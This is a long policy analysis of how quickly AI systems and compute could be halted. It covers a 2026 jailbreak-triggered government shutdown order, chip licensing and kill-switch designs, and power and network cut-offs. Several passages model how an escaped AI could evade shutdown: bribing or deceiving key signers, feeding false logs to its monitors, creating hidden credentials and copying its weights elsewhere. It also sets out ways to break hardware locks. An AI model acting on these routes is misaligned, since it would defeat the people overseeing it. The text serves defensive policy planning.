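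Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but disputed that it mattered. Its staff found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models they tried could write the same exploit. The company also argued that a general standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. It wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who also thought the response went far beyond what the research supported.

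Officials were worried because they believed the jailbreak could give Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. One official told Axios that no other company's model reached the bar Mythos had set. On that view it hardly mattered that the demonstration was trivial, because somebody had got around the safeguards within days of the launch. Anthropic's tests weaken this argument by showing that the demonstration needed nothing special from Fable 5, but they can't rule out that a more determined user would have got further. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the report seriously and pausing access or fixing the flaw.

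On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and access returned on 1 July. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more innocent requests for help with code. The government had needed about a day to stop the model and more than two weeks to decide that it could run again. An emergency pause would also have to come before the investigation. That order is tolerable when a mistake means 19 days without one company's newest product.

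### How far the June case carries

The government got a leading model offline in about a day without a treaty, special hardware or a law written for the purpose. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off switch is "probably technically trivial", and he thinks local measures could be enough for the incidents so far. The next such order might take even less time. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the letter had created a de facto licensing regime, because companies would not want to cross the White House again. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, although OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

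Even a company that obeys the law promptly can resist an informal request. Anthropic did so for most of Friday and complied only when it received a legal order, so a plan that depends on developers cooperating voluntarily should probably allow for a delay of several hours.

The legal instrument, an export control, also suited the purpose badly because it restricts only foreigners. The order became a general shutdown only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality and so could not keep serving just Americans. Nothing in the order prevented American staff from training a successor. Nor did it restrict hardware. Anthropic's other models stayed online, and the chips that had run Fable 5 could presumably have been used for something else.

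A global halt would need the same compliance from every large developer and cloud company at once. If officials sent the letter to ten companies, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of complying within a day, the chance that all ten would do so would be about 35 per cent. In practice the companies would watch each other, and each would find it easier to stop if its rivals had stopped and harder if they hadn't. Anthropic didn't face this problem in June because the order covered only Anthropic.

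No foreign government took part in the June decision either. The US government locked out all foreign citizens, including those of its allies. A pause would need some of those allies, and China, to switch off their own machines. Fable 5 also did nothing to stay online, and Anthropic and its cloud partners could stop every copy they were serving. A letter to those companies would not stop a system that had copied itself elsewhere. Vermeer described stopping such things on a global scale as "an almost impossible thing to do".

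### Other capitals

The World Health Organization's response to COVID-19 is the most useful comparison for an emergency decision that crosses borders. The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Its emergency committee, a panel of outside experts, met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency. The committee met again on 30 January and advised a declaration, which the Director-General made the same day. That was 30 days after the WHO learned of the cluster and eight days after the committee first met. Under the WHO's rules the committee only advises and the Director-General decides, but he still waited for the experts to agree.

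Some of the members who held back in January thought it too early for a declaration, given that it was all-or-nothing, and the committee suggested that the WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. The same concern applies to a compute pause. People who have only two options, one of them drastic, tend to wait while the evidence is mixed. This is another reason for a graduated response, which would let officials take useful steps before everybody was convinced.

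The WHO's task was easier in most respects. It had a treaty, a permanent staff, rules for convening the committee and five earlier declarations to learn from. Its declaration also did not require anyone to act, whereas an order to halt compute would cost money from the first hour. A compute pause is simpler in one respect, because an understanding between two governments, the United States and China, would cover most of the world's industrial-scale compute.

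After a three-day summit in Washington, the US and China announced on 26 September 2026 that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). China's statement was one page long and gave few details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led a first round of talks that month, and the two sides scheduled the next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

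Six weeks after the summit, the channel was still unfinished. Bessent said in a November speech that the two countries were creating a direct line for promptly notifying each other of serious incidents involving their own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи* (2026). It was still unclear whether the agreement would define an "incident" or who would sit at each end of the line, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. On 20 November Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. That agreement does not settle who may stop an AI in an emergency.

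There is no public sign that either government has used the channel. A possible occasion arose on 4 December, when the New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of using Artex, an AI hacking tool, to break into government networks, including some used by the CIA and the FBI. *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, a Reuters account in The Straits Times, includes a rebuttal from the Chinese embassy and an American congressman's call to action, but no mention of the channel. The affair would not fit Bessent's description anyway, because a government would be unlikely to use the channel to report its own spies to its rival.

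The channel would be better suited to an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that no deliberate attack was under way if American AI agents broke into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's did into Hugging Face. A call could help with that. Asking China to halt compute is a much bigger request, because it would have to stop its own data centres based on records that only an American company held. Washington would have to decide how much of those records to hand over. Caroline Zier, who leads national security strategic initiatives at OpenAI, has urged caution over what the United States shares with China and what it can expect in return, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That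 is sensible advice for ordinary talks, but in an emergency such bargaining would take days.

Several US departments could claim the decision. Commerce sent the June directive, Treasury leads the talks with China, and the Kill Switch Act would give its emergency power to Homeland Security. Mint reports that in November, Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote a chip export rule that Commerce then issued. If an alarm required Chinese cooperation, at least two departments would have to agree before anyone called Beijing, unless the President made the decision himself.

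### Agreeing on triggers in advance

The WHO's International Health Regulations already set agreed triggers for a few diseases. A government must report a single case of smallpox, for example, whatever the circumstances. Triggers like these could serve as the fire alarm that Yudkowsky says AI lacks. A compute treaty could similarly list events, such as a model copying its weights to outside machines, and specify a duty for each.

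After the June dispute Anthropic began work on something similar for jailbreaks, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its draft scale has four parts:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first part of the scale because weaker models could do the same things, and Anthropic would say it scored low on the second part too. With an agreed scale, officials might have asked for a fix instead of sending the letter. The scale would be of little use against loss of control, because it measures what a model lets a user do, not what the model does on its own. The companies it would bind are also drafting it. But its form is right for a trigger, because outsiders can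 repeat the measurement and the response depends on the result.

Agreed triggers would speed up the national decision and the consultation between governments, the two steps where people argue about what an event means. They would still require some judgement, because somebody would have to certify that the listed event had happened, and a government that disliked the consequence could dispute the certification.

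### Taking people out of the decision

OpenAI wants to automate the first step, with the stated goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

Automation would save at most the 30 minutes that staff now have to check a severe alert. Its larger benefit would be to stop staff from dismissing an alarm, as those on call did on 27 June.

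An automatic switch can respond only to what its monitor detects, however. Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. METR's researchers then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. Those tests date from the time of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. The monitoring may have improved since then, but so have the models.

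The other danger is that a switch that works without human approval will also work for anyone who can fake the signs that trigger it. A rival could use such a switch to shut down a company, and a hostile state could use a global one to shut down everybody. An AI system could also use it to disable its competitors' or defenders' tools. So the case for automation is strongest where a stop does little harm and is easy to undo, such as stopping one agent or one test run, and weakest for a halt of all industrial compute. Commercial tools already allow stops of different sizes. With the "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, an operator can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company's account.

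OpenAI has also told California's governor that it would support a legal requirement for "effective shutdown controls". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has called technical kill switches redundant. The June case gives her view some support for a company's own services, since Anthropic needed no special device to turn off its models.

### Making compute stop unless somebody renews it

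Another reform would have chips shut down unless authorities act to keep them running. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described to Hall a chip that stops working unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. In Buterin's version, three international bodies would all have to sign a renewal once a week.

In a deadlock, the chips keep running under an ordinary rule but stop under a renewal rule. Suppose that a doubtful alarm comes in and that each of three bodies independently has an even chance of favouring a halt. The chance of a halt is one in eight if all three must agree to halt, and seven in eight if all three must agree to continue. Because no government has to persuade another to halt, the renewal rule does more for the slowest political step than agreed triggers or automation do.

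Requiring all three signatures also makes accidental halts likely. If each body had a 1 per cent chance in any given week of failing to sign for a reason unconnected with AI, such as a technical fault or a trade dispute, there would be a 79 per cent chance of the chips stopping at least once in a year. Requiring only two signatures would cut that to about 1.5 per cent, though the true figure would be higher because two bodies could easily withhold their signatures over the same quarrel. Under that rule, a doubtful alarm would lead to a halt half the time.

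Governments might also withhold signatures on purpose. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, in response to American tariffs. A signature that keeps the world's data centres running would give its holder more leverage, which it could use every week. A two-of-three rule reduces that threat because no single body could stop the data centres alone. It seems the better choice, although it gives up some of the speed that makes renewal attractive.

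### Adding up the links

These episodes give a rough time for most of the steps. In the fast case, staff at the developer accept an alarm within OpenAI's 30 minutes and tell their government within an hour. The government decides in a day, about as long as the US government took in June. The other governments have agreed on the trigger beforehand and need only an hour to confirm it. The chips then stop in five hours, roughly as long as Anthropic took to disable Fable 5. Both one-hour figures are optimistic guesses.

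The middle case assumes that the developer takes nine days to understand what its agents did, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach, and one more day to tell the public. The government then takes five days, as long as the Australian agency took to pass its warning to the cyber-security authority. Other governments take eight days, the time between the WHO committee's first meeting and the declaration. The chips keep running for another three and a half days, half of a weekly licence period.

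In the slow case, the developer takes 55 days to discover what the first sign means, as OpenAI's staff did, and another 26 days to prepare a report, as OpenAI did for Australia. The government will not act until it finishes a review like the one in June, which took 18 days. Other governments take 30 days, as the WHO did, and the licences have a full week left to run.

| Link in the chain | Fast | Middling | Slow |
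|---|---|---|---|
| Developer understands the sign | 30 minutes | 9 days | 55 days |
| Developer tells its government | 1 hour | 1 day | 26 days |
| Government decides | 1 day | 5 days | 18 days |
| Other capitals agree | 1 hour | 8 days | 30 days |
| Chips stop | 5 hours | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| **Total** | **about 32 hours** | **26.5 days** | **136 days** |

The totals would be shorter if some of these steps overlapped. For example, governments might consult each other while the developer was still investigating. If every government decided instantly, the middling case would fall to 13.5 days and the slow one to 88. Both would still be too late for a system that needs ten days to become uncontainable, as in the earlier example.

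## A licence built into the chips

After governments agree on a halt, someone still has to stop the chips. In June Anthropic did this itself by disabling two of its own models. Buterin's renewal rule would make every industrial AI chip depend on a compute licence, a signed authorisation that lapses unless the authorities renew it, so stopping the chips would no longer be up to their owners.

### How the weekly signature would work

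Under the scheme in *d/acc*, manufacturers would add a trusted security module to each new industrial AI chip. The module would check weekly signatures from the three international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. Each body would sign with its own private key. Every module would hold the three matching public keys, which can verify signatures but not produce them.

The same three signatures would work on every chip in the world. If a government wanted its army's data centres to keep running during a pause, it would need all three bodies to sign, and everybody else's chips could then run on the same signatures. A legal order doesn't prevent such exemptions, because whoever drafts it can write one in.

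The three bodies could still sign in secret and give the signatures to one favoured government. Buterin's optional remedy would have each module also require proof that the signatures are on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single party can rewrite. Every chip owner could then copy them. The proof would be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it.

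Shared signatures are also easy to deliver. With today's common methods, three take up a few hundred bytes. A government could broadcast them by radio, and a military data centre with no internet connection could receive them without sending anything out. Buterin expected the nuisance of fetching a signature every week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to consumer devices.

The weak spot is timekeeping. An owner could record one week's signatures and replay them a month later, so the module needs an accurate clock. If the owner can slow or reset that clock, old signatures will keep working. Buterin does not explain how the module would keep time.

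He does suggest random inspections to check that manufacturers install the modules. Sampling would work well on chips that inspectors can reach. If 1 per cent of a company's chips lacked the module, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time, but sampling would miss any chips that a state has hidden.

### Licences for individual chips

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed operating licences for data-centre AI chips in January 2024, before Buterin's essay. CNAS (2024) wanted to pair the licences with verification, in which a chip's user makes a claim that others can check, such as how much computation a training run used. It argued that neither measure needs secret monitoring or a back door, and noted that many multiplayer games already use a security device in the player's computer to prevent cheating.

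Most later designs license chips one at a time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent training runs above a set size. Under its offline licensing method, an authority permits each chip a set number of calculations. A chip that reaches its limit shuts down or slows severely, and the owner has to ask for more. The licence can arrive on a storage device, so the method works without an internet connection. The authority might normally approve requests automatically, and it would refuse them to order a pause.

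Their other main tool is a tamper-proof cap on the calculations that go into one model. Limiting each chip's own count would not enforce the cap, because a run of 10^25 calculations, a threshold that regulatory proposals often mention, needs only 10^21 from each of 10,000 chips. A chip that performs 10^15 calculations a second does that many in under twelve days. The secure processors would therefore attach a receipt to each intermediate result and pass it on, so that somebody could add up the total used to make the finished model. A developer might still evade the cap by dividing the work into smaller runs. The cap also would not stop a finished model that is already running, so licensing is closer to what a standby pause needs.

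Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives the most detailed design for the lock itself. He would scatter thousands of small security blocks across each chip, and each would control some simple but essential operation, such as routing data. A block works in four steps:

- it generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once;
- the owner sends the nonce to the authority, which signs a licence valid for that number alone;
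- the block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance;
- each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip.

The allowance is also zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie chose a lock that closes by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

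Nonces prevent replay, since an old licence never matches a new nonce. But because each licence works for only one block, the authority can renew some chips and not others, which allows the exemptions Buterin wanted to rule out. Ten million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewed daily, would need ten billion licences a day, or about 116,000 a second. The signing keys would therefore have to be kept in an automated system that is always online, whereas three people could produce Buterin's signatures once a week on machines that are never connected to a network. Each chip would also have to send out about ten kilobytes of nonces, which Petrie admits may worry data centres that have disconnected from outside networks to prevent leaks.

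*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more adaptable design, which seals the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can monitor everything going in and out. That processor could verify claims about the chip's work without revealing secrets, or enforce rules that a group of states had signed. The chip would stop if its owner failed to install a regular update, for example every three months. Governments could shorten that interval in a crisis, but the new interval would presumably arrive as an update too, so an unwilling owner could delay it for up to three months. The design is better suited to a lasting treaty with changing rules than to a sudden halt.

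### Accidental halts and the speed of a real one

With weekly signatures, the chips can run for up to seven days after the bodies decide to stop signing. The bodies also have to sign on time every week, for years, as long as they want the chips to keep running.

Suppose each body misses its signature in only 0.1 per cent of weeks, or about one week in 19 years, instead of the 1 per cent assumed earlier. Together the bodies must still provide 156 signatures a year, so the annual chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^156, or about 14 per cent. Over ten years the chance is 79 per cent. The resulting halt would end when the missing signature arrived, so it might last hours instead of years, but it would affect every licensed data centre at once.

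A grace period fixes most of this. If each signature lasts longer than the gap between signings, a short delay does no harm. Petrie also suggests licences that last for days, so that people have time to restore a broken connection. But a grace period slows the halt in a real emergency, because the chips keep running until it ends. Signing more often offsets this delay.

| Bodies sign | Each signature lasts | Chips stop, after signing ends | Longest harmless delay |
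|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 7 days | within 7 days | none |
| Weekly | 10 days | in 3 to 10 days | 3 days |
| Daily | 3 days | in 2 to 3 days | 2 days |
| Hourly | 1 day | in 23 to 24 hours | 23 hours |

Daily signatures that last three days look better than Buterin's weekly ones. The chips would stop within three days instead of seven, and a signing body could be two days late without stopping them. But in the previous section's middle case, a halt took 26.5 days from the first sign, and daily signing would save only about one of them.

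Frequent signing also gives the bodies a reason to prepare and store signatures in advance, in case staff fall ill or a building burns down. Anyone who obtained the stored signatures could keep the chips running until the signatures ran out. A grace period is a safer way to cover an interruption in signing.

### What the chips can do now

No chip on sale in December 2026 has a lock of this kind, but some of the parts exist. Intel sells Xeon processors with features that customers can unlock later through its On Demand scheme, which Al Ramiah and colleagues cite as a precedent for licensing. In a January 2024 article on the CNAS website, Fist noted that Nvidia's training chips already contained secure cryptographic modules. The article also described a demonstration in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, and the start-up Mithril Security used an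 Intel processor's security module to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model.

These modules may be less secure than they sound. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), leading AI chips lack a hardware security module, a dedicated and hardened component for guarding keys. Nvidia's AI chips, for example, have a broader-purpose system processor instead. Axios reports that CNAS itself thinks existing versions of its licensing technology would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

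Progress since then has mostly been in tracking chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool verifies the location and identity of customers' products and already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. That would be about 1 per cent of the illustrative world stock of ten million used earlier. Nvidia gave neither a start date nor the exact method of checking location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

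Fleet Intelligence cannot stop a chip. Nvidia says the software only reads data and cannot change how a GPU operates. Converge Digest reports that Nvidia has also ruled out kill switches and back doors. On Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the tool also supports attestation, a cryptographic check that a GPU is running approved, unaltered firmware (the built-in software that controls it). A firmware lock would need a check like this, because otherwise an owner could replace the firmware with a version that has no lock. Converge Digest says the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, does not support the check.

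The Chip Security Act, a proposed US law, would have chipmakers track the location of advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspected that prohibited users had obtained them, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*. The methods under discussion include inspections, written statements by companies and location signals from the chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes checking location by sending the chip a cryptographic challenge and timing its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a ten-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres.

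The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a former chip designer who co-sponsored the tracking bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s.

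Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill into the annual defence package, which has passed every year for half a century. The bill was not yet law. It would apply to exported advanced chips, so it would not cover data centres in the United States.

Foster's own plan had gone further. He told Reuters that he also wanted to prevent chips from starting up without a proper export licence, which is the closest any American lawmaker has come to proposing a compute licence. By contrast, the draft Chip Security Act forbids features that disable a chip without due process and leaves even slowing chips to a later study, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A licence that lapses for everybody at once could break the due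 process rule.

The bill's sponsors want to know which chips have reached China, which takes a control that can tell one chip from another, whereas a halt without exemptions needs a control that can't distinguish between them. Current work on chip security could therefore produce good attestation and tracking without bringing Buterin's switch much closer, though a register of where the chips are would help anyone who had to shut them down by other means.

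### How long fitting the chips would take

A rule that applied only to new chips would leave the existing ones unlicensed, but total computing power grows so fast that the old chips would soon be a small share of it. If the total triples every year and every new chip carries the module, the old chips' share falls to a third after one year, 11 per cent after two and about 1 per cent after four.

Growth may be slower than that. Petrie cites an estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months, or grows by a factor of 2.3 a year. The table also shows a much slower build-out.

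| Yearly growth | Unlicensed after 2 years | After 4 years | Time until a 90% cut is possible | Until a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 11% | 1% | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 2.3 times | 19% | 4% | 2.8 years | 5.5 years |
| 1.5 times | 44% | 20% | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |

These figures assume that nobody retires old chips. Normal retirement would shrink the unlicensed share faster, but owners who expected a pause would have a reason to keep any chip that could run through it. Buterin now also favours building data centres more slowly, but that would leave unlicensed chips as a large share of the total for much longer, as the last row shows.

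The share of computing power that a pause could cut starts to grow only when licensed chips leave the factory. Petrie notes that hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and Petrie and colleagues think their more ambitious system could take several years to develop. If governments ordered the module in January 2027, the first chips shipped two years later and the stock tripled every year, a 90 per cent cut would become possible in early 2031 and a 99 per cent cut in early 2033. In his January 2025 essay, Buterin considered a danger perhaps five years away, but in January 2030 a third of the stock would still be unlicensed.

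Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, estimated that new firmware might let some existing chips support offline licensing within a year. The chips would need three fairly common features: a check that firmware is genuine, protection against reinstalling an older version, and secure memory that survives a loss of power. Owners would also have to install the update, and those who disliked it might not.

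Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the tamper resistance of this approach as low, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) presents firmware measures as a supplement to export controls that is not meant to be perfectly secure. Low resistance might still be enough for a standby pause on much of the chip stock, because a large cloud company that obeys the law would install the update and not tamper with it. Firmware licences therefore seem worth having early, with hardware locks following in new chips.

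### Breaking the lock

A determined owner could try to bypass a security block on the chip with a focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and rewires microscopic circuits. A brief jolt of voltage or laser light can also make a circuit skip a check. Firmware locks and single modules are vulnerable because one successful attack may be enough. With thousands of security blocks on a chip, the attacker has to repeat the attack many times without damaging the chip. If each edit had a 1 per cent chance of ruining the chip, about one chip in 23,000 would survive 1,000 edits. If 500 edits were enough, about one in 150 would survive.

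Those odds assume the attacker has to defeat the blocks one by one. If the blocks share a design, a single flaw in it could defeat them all at once. Petrie would therefore mix several designs in each chip, including some that use no cryptography. One block without cryptography would hold 10,000 secret bits and require 50 of them in each licence. After about 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know half the bits. Guessing the unknown half of a new licence would take 2^25 attempts, or about a year at one attempt a second.

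Hardware locks have a poor record. A specialist interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* said that security researchers had broken every hardware security module they had got hold of. Chip owners would have the same opportunity, and could work on the problem for years before any halt. But a pause that aims to stop 90 to 99 per cent of compute can tolerate some broken locks. Petrie's goal is to prevent unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips at a time. A method that took a week in a laboratory for each chip would be little use on that scale, but a cheap method that spread widely would defeat the pause.

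The chip's response to tampering also matters. Visible traces of tampering are enough for checking past use, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Limiting future use requires an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before the attacker gets through. During a halt, an inspector who found 50,000 opened enclosures a month later would be too late to stop the chips from being used. Petrie and colleagues' design would wipe the chip's secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to destroy it. They would keep the trigger inside the enclosure so that nobody could set it off remotely.

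A manufacturer could also sabotage the lock before the chip is sold. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the ways of checking that a factory has made what the design specifies and found that no single technique gives enough protection. Petrie suggests auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. That would require rival governments to open their most advanced factories to each other.

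### Attacking the signers

Somebody who stole the signing keys could skip all of that work, because every chip would accept their forged licences. Buterin's rule that all three signatures are required makes such a theft difficult. If each key had a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of all three being stolen that year would be one in a million. If only two of the three signatures were required, the chance of a thief getting enough keys would be about one in 3,400.

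The signing bodies could also keep their keys in hardware security modules. Unlike the chip owners' modules, these could stay in a guarded room, where an attacker can't spend months taking them apart.

Destroying keys is as serious as stealing them. If an attacker destroyed a key that every chip required, the chips could never run again. Under the three-out-of-three rule, losing any one key would have this effect. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in different parts of the world, although each backup is another copy that could be stolen. The two-out-of-three rule, preferred in the previous section because it prevents accidental halts, also still works if one key is lost. But it increases the risk from theft and coercion, since two bodies under pressure could keep the world's chips running against the will of the third.

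Replacing a stolen key would be hard. Petrie would fix the public keys permanently in the circuitry, so a stolen private key would work for the life of the chip. He suggests different keys for different batches to limit the damage. But then the signers could renew one batch and not another, and a government whose army had bought a whole batch would have its exemption. If firmware held the keys instead, the signers could replace them, but the manufacturer's firmware key would become a target, because anyone who had it could install firmware without the lock.

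An escaped AI would have a strong reason to attack the signers, since their signatures would keep its copies running. In July, agents took administrator-level control of one of OpenAI's internal servers, which shows that attacks on ordinary networked machines are already realistic. The best protection is to keep the signing keys off any network and require people to be present whenever the signers use them. This is much easier with one signature a week than with billions of licences a day. Proof of publication would also help, because a thief would have to post any forged signatures on the public ledger, where everyone would see that the keys were no longer safe.

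Keeping the keys offline does not stop an AI from bribing or threatening the officials who use them, or from impersonating their superiors. The AI could also feed officials reassuring evidence so that they keep signing in good faith. Under Buterin's rule, it would have to succeed with all three bodies every week, because any one of them could stop the chips by refusing to sign. A hostile state or a careless official could also stop the chips, and that risk may be unavoidable if the switch is to be hard for an AI to disable.

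Whoever holds the keys could abuse them. Petrie and colleagues concede that a global system for controlling compute has significant potential for abuse, and they propose requiring several major states to approve every rule. With one signature for all chips, a government that wanted to switch off a rival's data centres would also have to switch off its own. Petrie has suggested that future licences might permit only particular models or approved kinds of work. That could keep hospital systems and defensive tools running through a pause, but it would also let the keyholders decide which companies and countries could use AI.

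## Cutting power, networks and accounts

Locks built into new chips could not cover 90 per cent of the world's AI hardware before about 2031. In an emergency before then, officials would have to rely on existing passwords, network links, switches inside data centres and the electricity supply. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), written for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines these options and finds that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently cut the electricity to an escaped AI system both quickly and legally.

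They considered only US authority and an intermediate threat, in which a moderately capable system runs on identifiable hardware and its developer can't shut it down. They think people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. That would be of little help to a standby pause, because the best time to act is early, when the evidence is still doubtful and officials have the weakest excuse for breaking the law.

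### Six rungs

Colgan and colleagues order the possible responses so that the least precise and most costly come last. The actors and reasons for failure in this table are theirs. The times are rough estimates, based partly on the incidents of 2026, and assume that whoever has to act is willing.

| Rung | Who acts | Time needed | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | Minutes to weeks | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
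| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud company | Minutes to hours | It holds accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | About 5 hours | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | 1 to 6 hours | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, building operator | Hours to days | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
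| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Seconds to disconnect, days for the fuel to run out | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

Cutting the power matters only when the earlier steps have failed. The developer may refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or may be unable to. The system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people may not agree in time that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause all four failures by deceiving, persuading or threatening people.

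This makes the combined safeguards weaker than they look. If five safeguards each failed independently one time in ten, all five would fail together once in 100,000 cases. But if a system could undermine all of them at once in one case in a hundred, total failure would be about a thousand times more likely.

*AI Kill Switches* (2026), by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), instead sorts the options into levels of intervention that run from hardware and buildings to software and communications. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical control to carry out an order and may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Each level also offers narrow and broad actions. An operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and a network company can block one internet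 address or cut the links between many. So an action low on the Brown ladder can still be fairly precise, provided that somebody knows which chips to turn off.

CSET's team would have anyone issuing a shutdown order answer four questions:

- Where is the incident coming from?
- What is the least disruptive action that will stop it?
- Who controls the means of doing that, and how can officials reach them?
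- How will anyone check that it worked?

Colgan and colleagues complain that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. Most of CSET's questions are about how to carry it out.

### Finding and cutting off the system

Companies could switch off individual servers, but Axios notes that a powerful system runs across many machines and has no single plug to pull. An agent is usually a small program that sends requests to a model and acts on the replies. The program could move to almost any computer, but a leading model needs a server full of AI chips. As long as every copy of the program depends on the developer's hosted model, the developer can stop them all by closing their accounts or shutting down the model.

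Cutting power, networks and accounts no longer works once the weights have been copied elsewhere. Copying one terabyte, a plausible size for a leading model, takes about 13 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if a system can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They add that some agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, and they limit their analysis to systems that can't.

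The attack in their own example is slower but still hard to stop. A developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation centre, a building that rents space, power and network connections to many companies. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list of its access. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

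The developer in this example controls neither the modified agent nor the hardware. The AI Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't help either, because a mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from one system. The building's operator is best placed to act but may never have heard of the agent.

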